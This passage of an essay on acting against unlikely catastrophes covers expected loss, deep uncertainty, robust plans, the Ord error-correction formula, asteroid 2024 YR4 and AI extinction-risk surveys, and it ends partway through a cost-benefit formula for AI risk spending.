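# Acting on unlikely catastrophes: precaution, robust planning and their use in AI policy

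## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

A low-probability, high-impact scenario is an event that seems unlikely during the period a planner has to cover but would cause very large or irreversible harm. The usual examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid strikes and extreme climate change. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), a paper on how United States federal agencies should weigh such dangers, also includes artificial intelligence.

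Governments usually have to decide how much to spend on guarding against these events before anyone can show how likely they are. Environmental lawyers, flood engineers and decision theorists have each developed ways to reason about this problem. Much of their work rests on the argument that a catastrophe can be unlikely and still bad enough to justify acting now, and that people who disagree about its probability can sometimes still agree on a plan.

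### The terms, in one flood-defence example

Suppose a storm surge that overtopped a coastal town's dike would do €400 million of damage, and the town's engineers agree, from long tide records, that the chance of one is 1 in 200 in any year. The *expected loss* is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Here there is only one possible loss, so the expected loss is €400 million × 1/200, or €2 million a year. The town would lose nothing in nearly every year and €400 million in a rare one, so the figure is more useful to a national treasury with hundreds of dikes than to a town with one.

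Regulators use *risk* to mean the combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which is how *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe* (Wiener and Rogers, 2002) defines it. Decision theorists use the word more narrowly, for situations in which people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them (*Precautionary Principles*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The town is in that situation so far. If a higher dike would cost €1 million a year and stop the flood altogether, it would save more than it costs on average.

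Suppose the sea is rising, and two groups of engineers use different models of how fast the ice sheets melt. One group puts the yearly chance of a flood by mid-century at 1 in 50, the other at 1 in 1,000, and the tide records cannot settle which model is right. The expected loss is €8 million a year on the first estimate and €400,000 on the second, so the same €1 million dike either repays its cost eight times over or repays less than half of it. Residents also disagree about how to value the loss of the old harbour. This is a case of *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model linking actions to outcomes, or the value of the outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) gives a similar definition and lists water planning, energy and coastal resilience as areas where deep uncertainty is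 common.

A *scenario* is a consistent description of one way the future could go: half a metre of sea-level rise by 2100, say, with storms as they are now and a town twice the size. A planner can ask how each possible dike would fare in that scenario without first saying how likely it is. (The phrase "low-probability, high-impact scenario" is looser, because it already carries a judgement that the event is unlikely.)

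Phillips-Robins rejects deep uncertainty as a concept for policymakers. The argument draws on the economist Milton Friedman, who held that we may treat people as if they had assigned a probability to every event, whatever they say about it. Someone who takes the subway to work has in effect judged the chance of an attack on it that day to be negligible. Similarly, a council that leaves its dike as it is has in effect bet against a flood, even if it declines to give a probability. Phillips-Robins concludes that officials should state the probabilities their decisions already imply and try to improve them.

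This is a good answer to anyone who treats "we cannot know" as a reason to stop thinking about likelihood, but it helps the town less. If the council refuses to spend €1 million a year to guard against a €400 million loss, an observer can infer that it puts the chance below 1 in 400, or else that it was short of money. That inference doesn't give the council a probability it has grounds to believe. And if its seven members each hold a different probability, the council has no single probability at all. Such disagreement is part of what deep uncertainty means.

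### The argument in premises

1. Inaction is itself a choice, and it has risks.
2. A small probability of a very large loss can outweigh the cost of protection.
3. Nobody can settle the probability, in many cases, before the decision falls due.
4. Some plans do acceptably across the whole disputed range of probabilities.
5. So decision-makers should choose among those plans instead of waiting for certainty.

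The first premise is close to true by definition, since a town that leaves its dike alone has picked one of its options, but people still forget it. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, stress that deciding not to cut emissions amounts to deciding to keep adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere, and so is not a neutral default. The premise leaves open how large the risks of inaction are, which is an empirical question.

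Premise 2 is arithmetic, and the word "can" matters because the result depends on the odds. A loss of €400 million outweighs a yearly cost of €1 million at odds of 1 in 200, but not at 1 in 1,000. The inputs require value judgements. Someone has to put a figure on drowned people and a lost harbour, and accept an average as a guide to a decision that the town will make only once.

The third premise is empirical, true in some cases and false in others. Whether it holds depends on how long learning takes compared with the *lead time*, the time between deciding on a measure and its taking effect. If a dike takes fifteen years to plan and build, and it takes thirty years of gauge readings to distinguish a slow rise from a fast one, the council has to decide before it knows which is happening. If a survey next spring would settle the question, premise 3 is false and the argument fails.

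Premise 4 combines a question of fact with a value judgement. Suppose the council raises the dike by half a metre now, on foundations broad enough to carry another metre later. The broad foundations will be wasted if the sea barely rises, and building to full height at once would have been cheaper if it rises fast. But the plan is tolerable in both cases, which makes it a *robust plan*, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it is the best plan in none of them. Whether such a plan exists is a question of fact. If the disputed range of sea-level rise spans several metres, every plan the town can afford may fail somewhere within it. What counts as "acceptable", such as one flood in a century or one in a thousand years, is a value judgement for the council and its voters.

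The conclusion depends on the four premises and also on the judgement that avoiding an unacceptable result matters more than getting the best result on average. A councillor who trusts the 1-in-1,000 estimate and wants the most for the town's money can accept all four premises and still vote against the dike. The conclusion rules out waiting for certainty, but not waiting two years for a particular survey if the town would come through those two years acceptably in all the futures under dispute.

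### Three claims about uncertainty

Much of the quarrel over precaution comes from running together three claims about what uncertainty implies.

The most modest claim is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" protective measures. The principle applies only to threats of "serious or irreversible" damage and only to "cost-effective" measures. The second limit is missing from the otherwise very similar sentence that Wiener and Rogers quote from the Bergen Declaration of 1990. Because of that limit, a government can reject a sea wall that would achieve too little for its price and still act consistently with Principle 15, but it cannot do so if it rejects a cost-effective wall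 because the oceanography is unfinished.

Wiener and Rogers point out that full scientific certainty never arrives, so this claim rules out one bad argument without settling what to do. Critics go further and call it empty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks everyone already complies with it. But regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved the causal link, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Asbestos and lung disease are the standard example. A rule that removed this excuse would have had some content, though it would not have told regulators which controls to impose.

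Lewandowsky and colleagues carefully defend a bolder claim, that uncertainty calls for *stronger* action. They take the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide, hold its average at 3 °C, and widen the spread of possible values. When the standard deviation rises from 0.5 °C to 2.5 °C, the chance of more than 5 °C of warming rises from 0.06 per cent to 14.5 per cent. The chance of less than 2 °C also rises, from about 1 per cent to 42.5 per cent, but the two changes don't cancel out if each further degree does more damage than the one before (a convex damage function). If damage is proportional to the square of the warming, for instance, average damage is proportional to the square of the average warming plus the variance. More variance then means more expected damage, even if the average warming stays the same.

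That result depends on the damage being convex, which is an empirical question. Climate damage is generally convex in economists' models, but other harms may not be. If two metres of water would destroy a town completely, four metres would do little more damage, so across that range a wider spread of possible depths does not raise the expected loss in the same way. The result also concerns only the expected damage from unabated emissions. Estimating how much a given policy would reduce that damage, and at what cost, takes a separate calculation.

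For dikes there is a version that needs no damage function. Hunter (2012), in *Simple technique for estimating allowance for uncertain sea-level rise*, worked out how far to raise a coastal defence so that the expected number of floods stays what it is today. The reasoning goes like this. For each possible rise in sea level, work out how many floods would overtop the present dike. Average those numbers, weighting each by the probability of that rise. Then find the extra height that brings the average back down to the present figure. Extreme high waters become rarer roughly exponentially with height, so ten centimetres more sea adds more floods than ten centimetres less would remove, and the high-end forecasts dominate the average. If the rise follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, the required height is

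*m* + *σ*² / 2*λ*

where *λ* measures how slowly high waters become rarer with height. Lewandowsky and colleagues apply the method to an expected rise of 0.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres and get a dike about 1 metre higher, which corresponds to a *λ* of roughly 0.13 metres. Half of the extra height is there purely because the forecast is uncertain.

The 1-metre allowance assumes an exponential pattern, which is a simplification but apparently a harmless one. Howard (2022), in *Tail behaviour of the statistical distribution of extreme storm surges*, reports that relaxing it changes the allowance by less than 5 centimetres at sites on the British coast. Hunter says the allowance also depends strongly on the probability distribution for sea-level rise, and that the calculation is objective only once someone has chosen that distribution. Under deep uncertainty, the engineers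 disagree about that very choice. Lewandowsky and colleagues extend their climate analysis to experts who disagree, and find that more disagreement makes a high risk of passing a temperature threshold more likely. However, their proof holds the experts' average probability fixed. When they let the average vary, using data from a real survey of experts, the effect appeared in most cases but not all.

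The remaining claim, that uncertainty favours robust plans, concerns which kind of plan to choose, not how much protection to buy. Under Hunter's method, a town council with an agreed forecast would build a metre now. A council that cannot agree on a forecast may do better with half a metre on broad foundations, which gives less protection today but more room to respond later. Showing that uncertainty raises expected damage is therefore not enough to show that the robust plan is right, and choosing the robust plan does not necessarily mean spending more.

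### The case against acting early

Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. If the council builds a high sea wall this year and the sea rises slowly, it can't recover the money. Ten more years of measurements might have let it build to the right height, or build nothing and spend the money on a hospital. A wider spread of forecasts raises the expected damage, but it can also raise the value of gathering more evidence before building, because there may be more to learn. The risk of waiting is that a surge hits the town before the wall is built.

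The other half of the opposing case is that protective measures carry their own risks. Regulators can mistakenly approve something that later does harm, or restrict something harmless. Wiener and Rogers discuss a 1978 argument that regulators should lean towards the second mistake, because missed dangers kill people, while false alarms only cost money. They reply that interventions also damage health and the environment, and call these side effects countervailing risks. For example, a dike can damage a salt marsh, and it can encourage people to build houses on the land behind it, so that a surge that overtops it drowns more people than a flood would have before the dike was built.

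Sunstein takes this point furthest, objecting in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that a strong precautionary principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", since every course carries some risk. Phillips-Robins gives examples in which both acting and not acting could lead to catastrophe: research on novel pathogens might stop the next pandemic or start it, and artificial intelligence might find cures for the worst diseases or destroy humanity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of precaution answer that the paralysis arises only if any risk at all triggers the principle and if the dangers of acting and not acting are about equal, which in past cases they typically were not.

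That reply seems right about asbestos, but it is less convincing where the dangers on both sides are large and nobody can compare them with confidence. The objection does not undermine premises 1 to 3, but it makes premise 4 harder to satisfy, because a plan has to perform acceptably when judged by the harms it causes as well as by the flood it prevents.

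## Estimating the probability and judging how far to trust it

To weigh the flood a dike might prevent against the harm the dike might do, the council needs at least a rough idea of how likely each is. It can count how often similar events have happened, calculate from a model it trusts, or ask experts, and most real estimates combine all three.

### Counting past cases

The town's original figure of 1 in 200 a year came from long tide records. A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which an analyst takes a frequency, and choosing one takes judgement. To estimate a driver's chance of an accident, an insurer might use everyone who drives in the same city, or only people of the same age with the same type of car. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor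 suggest that such choices might move the estimate by about 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. In politics the choice matters more. No country had left the euro by 2015, so anyone estimating the chance that Greece would leave could count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions, with no neutral way to choose among them. A reference class can also go out of date, as the town's tide records did once the sea began to rise.

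Yearly figures look small partly because a year is short. If a flood has a 1 per cent chance each year, the chance of at least one in forty years is about 33 per cent, because the chance of having none is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67 per cent. The town's two groups of engineers put the yearly chance at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, which makes the forty-year chances about 4 per cent and 55 per cent.

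This calculation assumes that the yearly chance is known and constant. Suppose a councillor thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, which averages 1 per cent. The forty-year chance is zero in the first case and about 55 per cent in the second, so the average is about 28 per cent, rather than the 33 per cent that a known yearly chance of 1 per cent would give.

### Calculating from a trusted model

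A telescope in Chile found asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, and astronomers had to estimate the probability that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. They understand gravity very well, so nearly all the uncertainty came from their measurements of the asteroid's path. They could work out the range of orbits that fitted the observations and calculate what share of them hit the Earth. Counting past impacts would not have helped much, because the question was where one particular asteroid would be on that date.

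On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-recommended collaboration of observers and modellers, issued *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which put the chance of impact at 1.3 per cent. The network sends such a notice when the chance exceeds 1 per cent and the object is larger than about 10 metres. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres across, and at the upper end of that range it could have caused blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. According to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026), no object had triggered such a notice before.

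The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). The European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8 per cent, according to its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). On 19 February, new observations from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the probability. It was 0.28 per cent by 20 February, according to Sky at Night Magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4*, and IAWN put it at 0.004 per cent by 23 February.

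Astronomers expected this pattern. The asteroid's possible positions on the day stretched across a long region of space that included the Earth. Each new observation shortened the region, so the Earth took up a growing share of it and the probability rose. Once the region no longer included the Earth, the probability fell to almost nothing. The January notice had warned that the figure might reach "a couple tens of percent" by April but would more likely drop back below 1 per cent.

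So the all-clear doesn't show that 3.1 per cent was a mistake. If the method is sound, about one in thirty objects that reach such a figure will hit, and one miss is too little evidence to test that rate. The asteroid still had a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon. Astronomers widely assumed they couldn't observe it again until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope found it in February 2026, and NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, estimates its diameter at about 61 metres and reports no possible impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

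### Allowing for a flawed argument

A calculated probability is only as good as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a risk has really given the probability of the catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. To get the probability that matters, someone has to add the case in which it isn't. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound":

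P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose a safety report arrives at one in a billion. It looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is:

(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

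That is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe happened, the most likely explanation would be that the report was wrong.

To judge whether 1 in 1,000 is a fair guess for the chance of a serious flaw, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers faced the scrutiny that those in leading journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues look for errors in the theory, the model and the arithmetic. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated the age of the Earth before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. The model can leave out part of a sound theory, and the arithmetic can be wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly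 from rounding and copying.

The correction matters only for very small probabilities. At its peak, the estimated chance of the asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth was 3.1 per cent. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is flawed, the corrected figure lies between about 3.1 and 3.2 per cent, however likely an impact would be in the flawed case. The correction matters much more for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where some people feared that collisions might create a black hole. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). When the estimate is that small, nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that it is wrong.

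Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* quotes Mangano's objection to Ord that "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything". Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence. The 2008 paper answers more fully that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel out.

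That deals with pencils, but Mangano had a point about colliders. Nobody has a good way to estimate P(X|not A), and whoever chooses it largely chooses the result. An older collider in the United States shows how much it matters. Physicists had put the risk that it would create a destructive form of matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. It had been running for five years when two researchers found a real gap in the argument: people could only ever be around to observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Once they had corrected for this, their estimate was below 1 in a trillion. The argument was flawed, and yet the risk, as far as anyone can tell, was tiny. (How small a probability people may ignore altogether is a separate question, which comes up later with extreme losses.)

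### Could the bomb have ignited the atmosphere?

In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction in the air. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the atmosphere would dissipate it. They concluded that the reactions could not, and the first test went ahead three years later.

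In the formula, their conclusion amounts to setting P(X|A) to zero. The remaining risk is then the chance that they made a serious error multiplied by the chance of ignition if they did. If both chances are 1 in 1,000, the risk is 1 in a million, and if both are 1 in 100, it is 1 in 10,000. These inputs are only illustrations, and there was no record of earlier atmospheric-ignition calculations to provide better ones.

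In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that a bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. As Ord and colleagues explain, the designers understood the theory but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. A missing reaction could also have undone the 1942 argument, and the 1954 designers missed one in a field they knew well, with a great deal at stake. However, the 1942 physicists only needed to show that ignition was out of reach, not to predict an exact yield. A calculation with a wide enough safety margin could survive an error that doubled or tripled the energy.

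The harmless outcome of the 1945 test is weak evidence about the size of the risk, since a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster still ends well 999 times in 1,000. More checking beforehand would have lowered the estimate, such as having a second team repeat the calculation or finding a separate argument for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws really are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

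Homeland Security News Wire holds up the 1942 work as an example for AI developers, who it says owe the public extraordinary evidence when they warn of extraordinary dangers. Under the formula, anyone who dismisses such dangers as one-in-a-million bears a similar burden, since that estimate requires great confidence in one's own reasoning. But the 1942 example is hard to follow, because the physicists had equations for how energy builds up and escapes in air, and nobody has anything comparable for AI.

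### Asking experts about AI

Narayanan and Kapoor review attempts to find a reference class for human extinction caused by AI: the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, accidents with mass deaths. None of these is much evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, but only for present technology, and people are worried about future technology. Some researchers have tried to build models, for example by assuming that an AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions far shakier than the ones behind asteroid forecasts, and the models don't address loss of control anyway, which leaves expert judgement as the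 basis for an estimate.

The best-known comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 and describes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. It asked 80 experts in various dangers and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to try to persuade each other (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The institute now also runs a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and published its newest risk figures in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A third source is the AI Impacts survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported its latest results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

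| Survey and date of answers | Respondents | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, June–October 2022 | 80 experts in several fields; 89 superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | AI experts 3%; superforecasters 0.38% |
| Same tournament | Same | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | AI experts 12%; superforecasters 2.13% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 10% |
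| Longitudinal panel, May–June 2026 | Experts from a panel that began with 339 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow; 10% if it is rapid |

These outcomes aren't the same, so the rows can't simply be ranked. In the tournament, where both groups answered the same questions, the median AI expert's probability of extinction was about eight times the median superforecaster's. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction at 12 per cent or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Few participants changed their minds during months of argument, even though there was money on offer for persuading others.

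The institute ran a smaller follow-up project in April and May 2023, reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. It had 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI examine why they disagreed. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

The 2026 panel's experts gave a much smaller chance of catastrophe by 2030, 0.08 per cent with slow progress and 1 per cent with rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't report a superforecaster median for that catastrophe, but it does for a lesser event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave that event a 70 per cent chance, compared with 62 per cent for experts and 35 per cent for the public. So superforecasters are probably not just less worried about AI in general. If the 2022 pattern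 still holds, they and the experts differ mainly over how likely serious harm is to grow into a global catastrophe.

The AI Impacts figure needs the most care. The median was 10 per cent in 2024, up from 5 per cent in the previous year's survey of 2,778 researchers, which was reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Only about 10 per cent of the people invited in 2024 replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. Answers also varied with the wording of the question. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave even odds only by 2098. According to Portfolio, the survey team can't fully explain the 56-year gap. If respondents were relying on a settled model of AI progress, their answers would be unlikely to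 differ so much with the phrasing.

Individual estimates became news in September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reported him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

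### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that Hinton's second remark should settle the matter for governments. Their essay was first published in 2024, and AI as Normal Technology reissued it in October 2026 with a preface saying that the newer estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones. They argue that these particular estimates come from no validated method, and that policymakers treat them as if they did. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and they don't object to forecasting in general (Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel).

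A forecaster's good record on elections or AI benchmarks cannot show whether they exaggerate the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so greatly overstates the rarest risks. Showing that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and around a trillion with another. So many are needed because few events in the sample have a true probability under 1 per cent, and each overstatement barely worsens the second forecaster's score.

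They also suspect that the errors lean towards overestimation, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. They say less about underestimation. They defend this by arguing that high estimates are being used to justify restrictions on people's freedom, so those who want the restrictions have to justify the estimates.

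That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it concerns who must prove their case and leaves open how large the risk is. A reader's comment on the essay makes a related point. The authors say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident whether a policy would raise or lower it.

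Another reply is that a decision may not need a precise figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that officials have to work with rough and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA of danger without large statistical trials to support them. Whether a range is enough depends on how high the risk must be to justify the burden of a measure. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert of 2022 can both support a precaution that is worth taking at any extinction risk above 0.1 per cent. They can't agree on one that is worth taking only above 1 per cent, and averaging their answers won't make either of them right. The truth may also lie outside the range, which only shows where a group of people disagreed.

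Defenders of forecasting add that a government which refuses to estimate a risk still acts as though it had an estimate. Phillips-Robins made the same argument about the town council, and here too it gives no grounds for the implied estimate. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a Metaculus product manager's reply to the essay, defends stated probabilities partly because they let others check who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, but they don't think the same of forecasts of extinction, for the reason given in the thought experiment about the two forecasters.

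The objection I find hardest to answer comes from another reader of the essay.

A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on what the forecaster assumes people will do to prevent it. Astronomers can state the risk from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, and a government can then ask how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to keep their systems under control as an ordinary part of making products that work. A forecaster who says 5 per cent may be assuming strict regulation or none, and a policymaker who doesn't know which can't tell how much a new rule would change the risk. The 2026 panel removed part of this ambiguity by asking separately about slow and rapid progress in AI capabilities, but its scenarios didn't vary how governments respond.

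### What to pass on

The asteroid notice of January 2025 shows well what an estimator should give the people who will compare costs. Besides the 1.3 per cent estimate, IAWN named the centres that had calculated it, gave a range for the asteroid's size, and said when new observations would be possible and how much they might change the estimate.

The town's engineers would likewise report both flood estimates, the ice model behind each, and how long they would need to collect gauge readings to decide between them. A single figure of 1 per cent would hide both the disagreement and the time needed to resolve it.

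Group median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 run from about 2 to 12 per cent, and many individual estimates fall outside that range. The forecasts are based on judgement, not a validated model, and don't specify what governments will do. The experts' answers suggest that the estimate should change with how fast AI advances by 2030, since their median is five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one.

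## Comparing the cost of acting with the expected loss

The town council now has two estimates of the yearly chance of a flood, 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000, and no way to choose between them. It can still work out how likely the flood would have to be for a higher dike to be worth its price, then ask the engineers whether the true chance is above or below that.

### The break-even test

Suppose a measure costs *C*, the catastrophe would cause a loss *L*, and the measure removes a share *e* of the risk. If the catastrophe has probability *p* without the measure, the expected loss falls from *pL* to (1 − *e*)*pL*, so the measure saves *epL* on average. That is more than it costs if

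*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

The *break-even probability* is the probability of catastrophe at which a protective measure's expected benefit equals its cost. If a government can spend $10 billion to halve the risk of a $1 trillion loss, the break-even probability is 10 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 2 per cent. Two ministers who put the risk at 5 and 30 per cent should both vote for the measure, because both estimates are above 2 per cent.

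The break-even chance for the town's €1 million dike is 1 in 400 a year. This falls between the two estimates, so the engineers still have to work out whether the true chance is higher or lower.

People argue much more about *p* than about *e*, which matters just as much. If the $10 billion measure removes 5 per cent of the risk instead of half, the break-even probability rises from 2 to 20 per cent. If it removes less than 1 per cent, it would not be worth its cost even if the catastrophe were certain. The loss *L* can also be hard to estimate, since it is an average over catastrophes of different sizes, and a few extreme ones may dominate it.

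The cost and the probability must also cover the same period. If a dike costs €1 million a year, the relevant probability is that of a flood in one year. If a single payment buys twenty years of protection, the relevant probability is that of a flood during those twenty years. This requirement causes trouble in a well-known calculation about AI, discussed below.

### How high to build a dike

The break-even test gives a yes or no answer about one measure. A dike can be any height, so the Netherlands needed something more after a storm surge in February 1953 broke its sea defences and killed more than 1,800 people. The mathematician David van Dantzig worked on the problem for the government's Delta Committee, and published his method as *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956). In a simplified form, it chooses the extra height *x* that minimises

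*kx* + (*V*/*d*) *p*₀ exp(−*ax*)

The first term is the cost of building, at *k* per metre. In the second, *V* is the damage a flood would do, *p*₀ is the yearly chance of a flood with the present dike, and *a* measures how quickly that chance falls as the dike rises. Multiplying *V* by the remaining chance gives the expected loss for one year. Dividing that by the discount rate *d* gives the total expected loss over all future years, in today's money.

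Each extra centimetre costs the same as the one before but prevents fewer floods. The best height is where the next centimetre costs exactly as much as it saves, so set the derivative to zero:

*k* = (*V*/*d*) *p*₀ *a* exp(−*ax*)

and solve for the height:

*x* = (1/*a*) ln(*aVp*₀ / *dk*)

The town faces a 1 in 200 chance each year of a flood that would cause €400 million in losses. If raising the dikes costs €40 million a metre, the discount rate is 2 per cent, and *a* is 3, the formula gives an increase of 67 centimetres. With this value of *a*, each extra metre cuts the chance of a flood to about a twentieth of what it was. Raising the dikes by 67 centimetres costs about €27 million and leaves an expected loss of about €13 million, compared with €100 million if the town does nothing.

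Putting the best height back into exp(−*ax*) shows that the remaining yearly chance of flooding is *dk*/(*aV*), which doesn't depend on *p*₀. For the town it is 1 in 1,500, however dangerous the present dike is. So the two groups of engineers can agree on the standard of safety even though they disagree about the present chance of flooding. They would still disagree about how much to build, since reaching 1 in 1,500 takes about 1.1 metres if the present chance is 1 in 50 and only 14 centimetres if it is 1 in 1,000. Because the height depends on the logarithm of the probability, a twentyfold difference in probability changes the height by only about one metre.

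The Delta Committee set its standards as probabilities. The dikes of central Holland had to withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year, and less populated stretches of coast had weaker standards. The formula also supports this difference, since a larger *V* calls for a smaller remaining chance of flooding. The engineers had to extrapolate because nobody has 10,000 years of tide readings, but they had decades of readings from a physical process. They also knew what a metre of dike cost and roughly how much protection it would give.

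### Putting a price on deaths

Van Dantzig's *V* has to include the people who would drown, and in a global catastrophe deaths make up most of the loss. Governments usually convert these deaths into money using the *value of a statistical life*, the total people will pay for small risk reductions that together save one life on average. The economist Justin Wolfers explains in the newsletter Platypus Economics (September 2026) that if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million to save one life on average.

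Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes how researchers estimate the value of a statistical life. They ask people what they would pay for safety, or look at what people already pay for smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

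Most such evidence concerns small risks. If a worker wants $1,000 a year to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, that implies a value of $10 million per life, but the same worker wouldn't necessarily pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance, and many people couldn't. Losing another dollar matters more to someone who has already given up half their income. Economists can model this, but they have to assume how quickly the value of an extra dollar rises as income falls, and the results depend heavily on that assumption.

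### How much to spend on AI risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this approach to human extinction caused by AI. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who works on long-run growth, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He grants that nobody thinks 4 per cent was the ideal amount. If AI is at least as dangerous, perhaps it deserves similar spending.

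His formula for the best share of income to spend, *s*, has three factors:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

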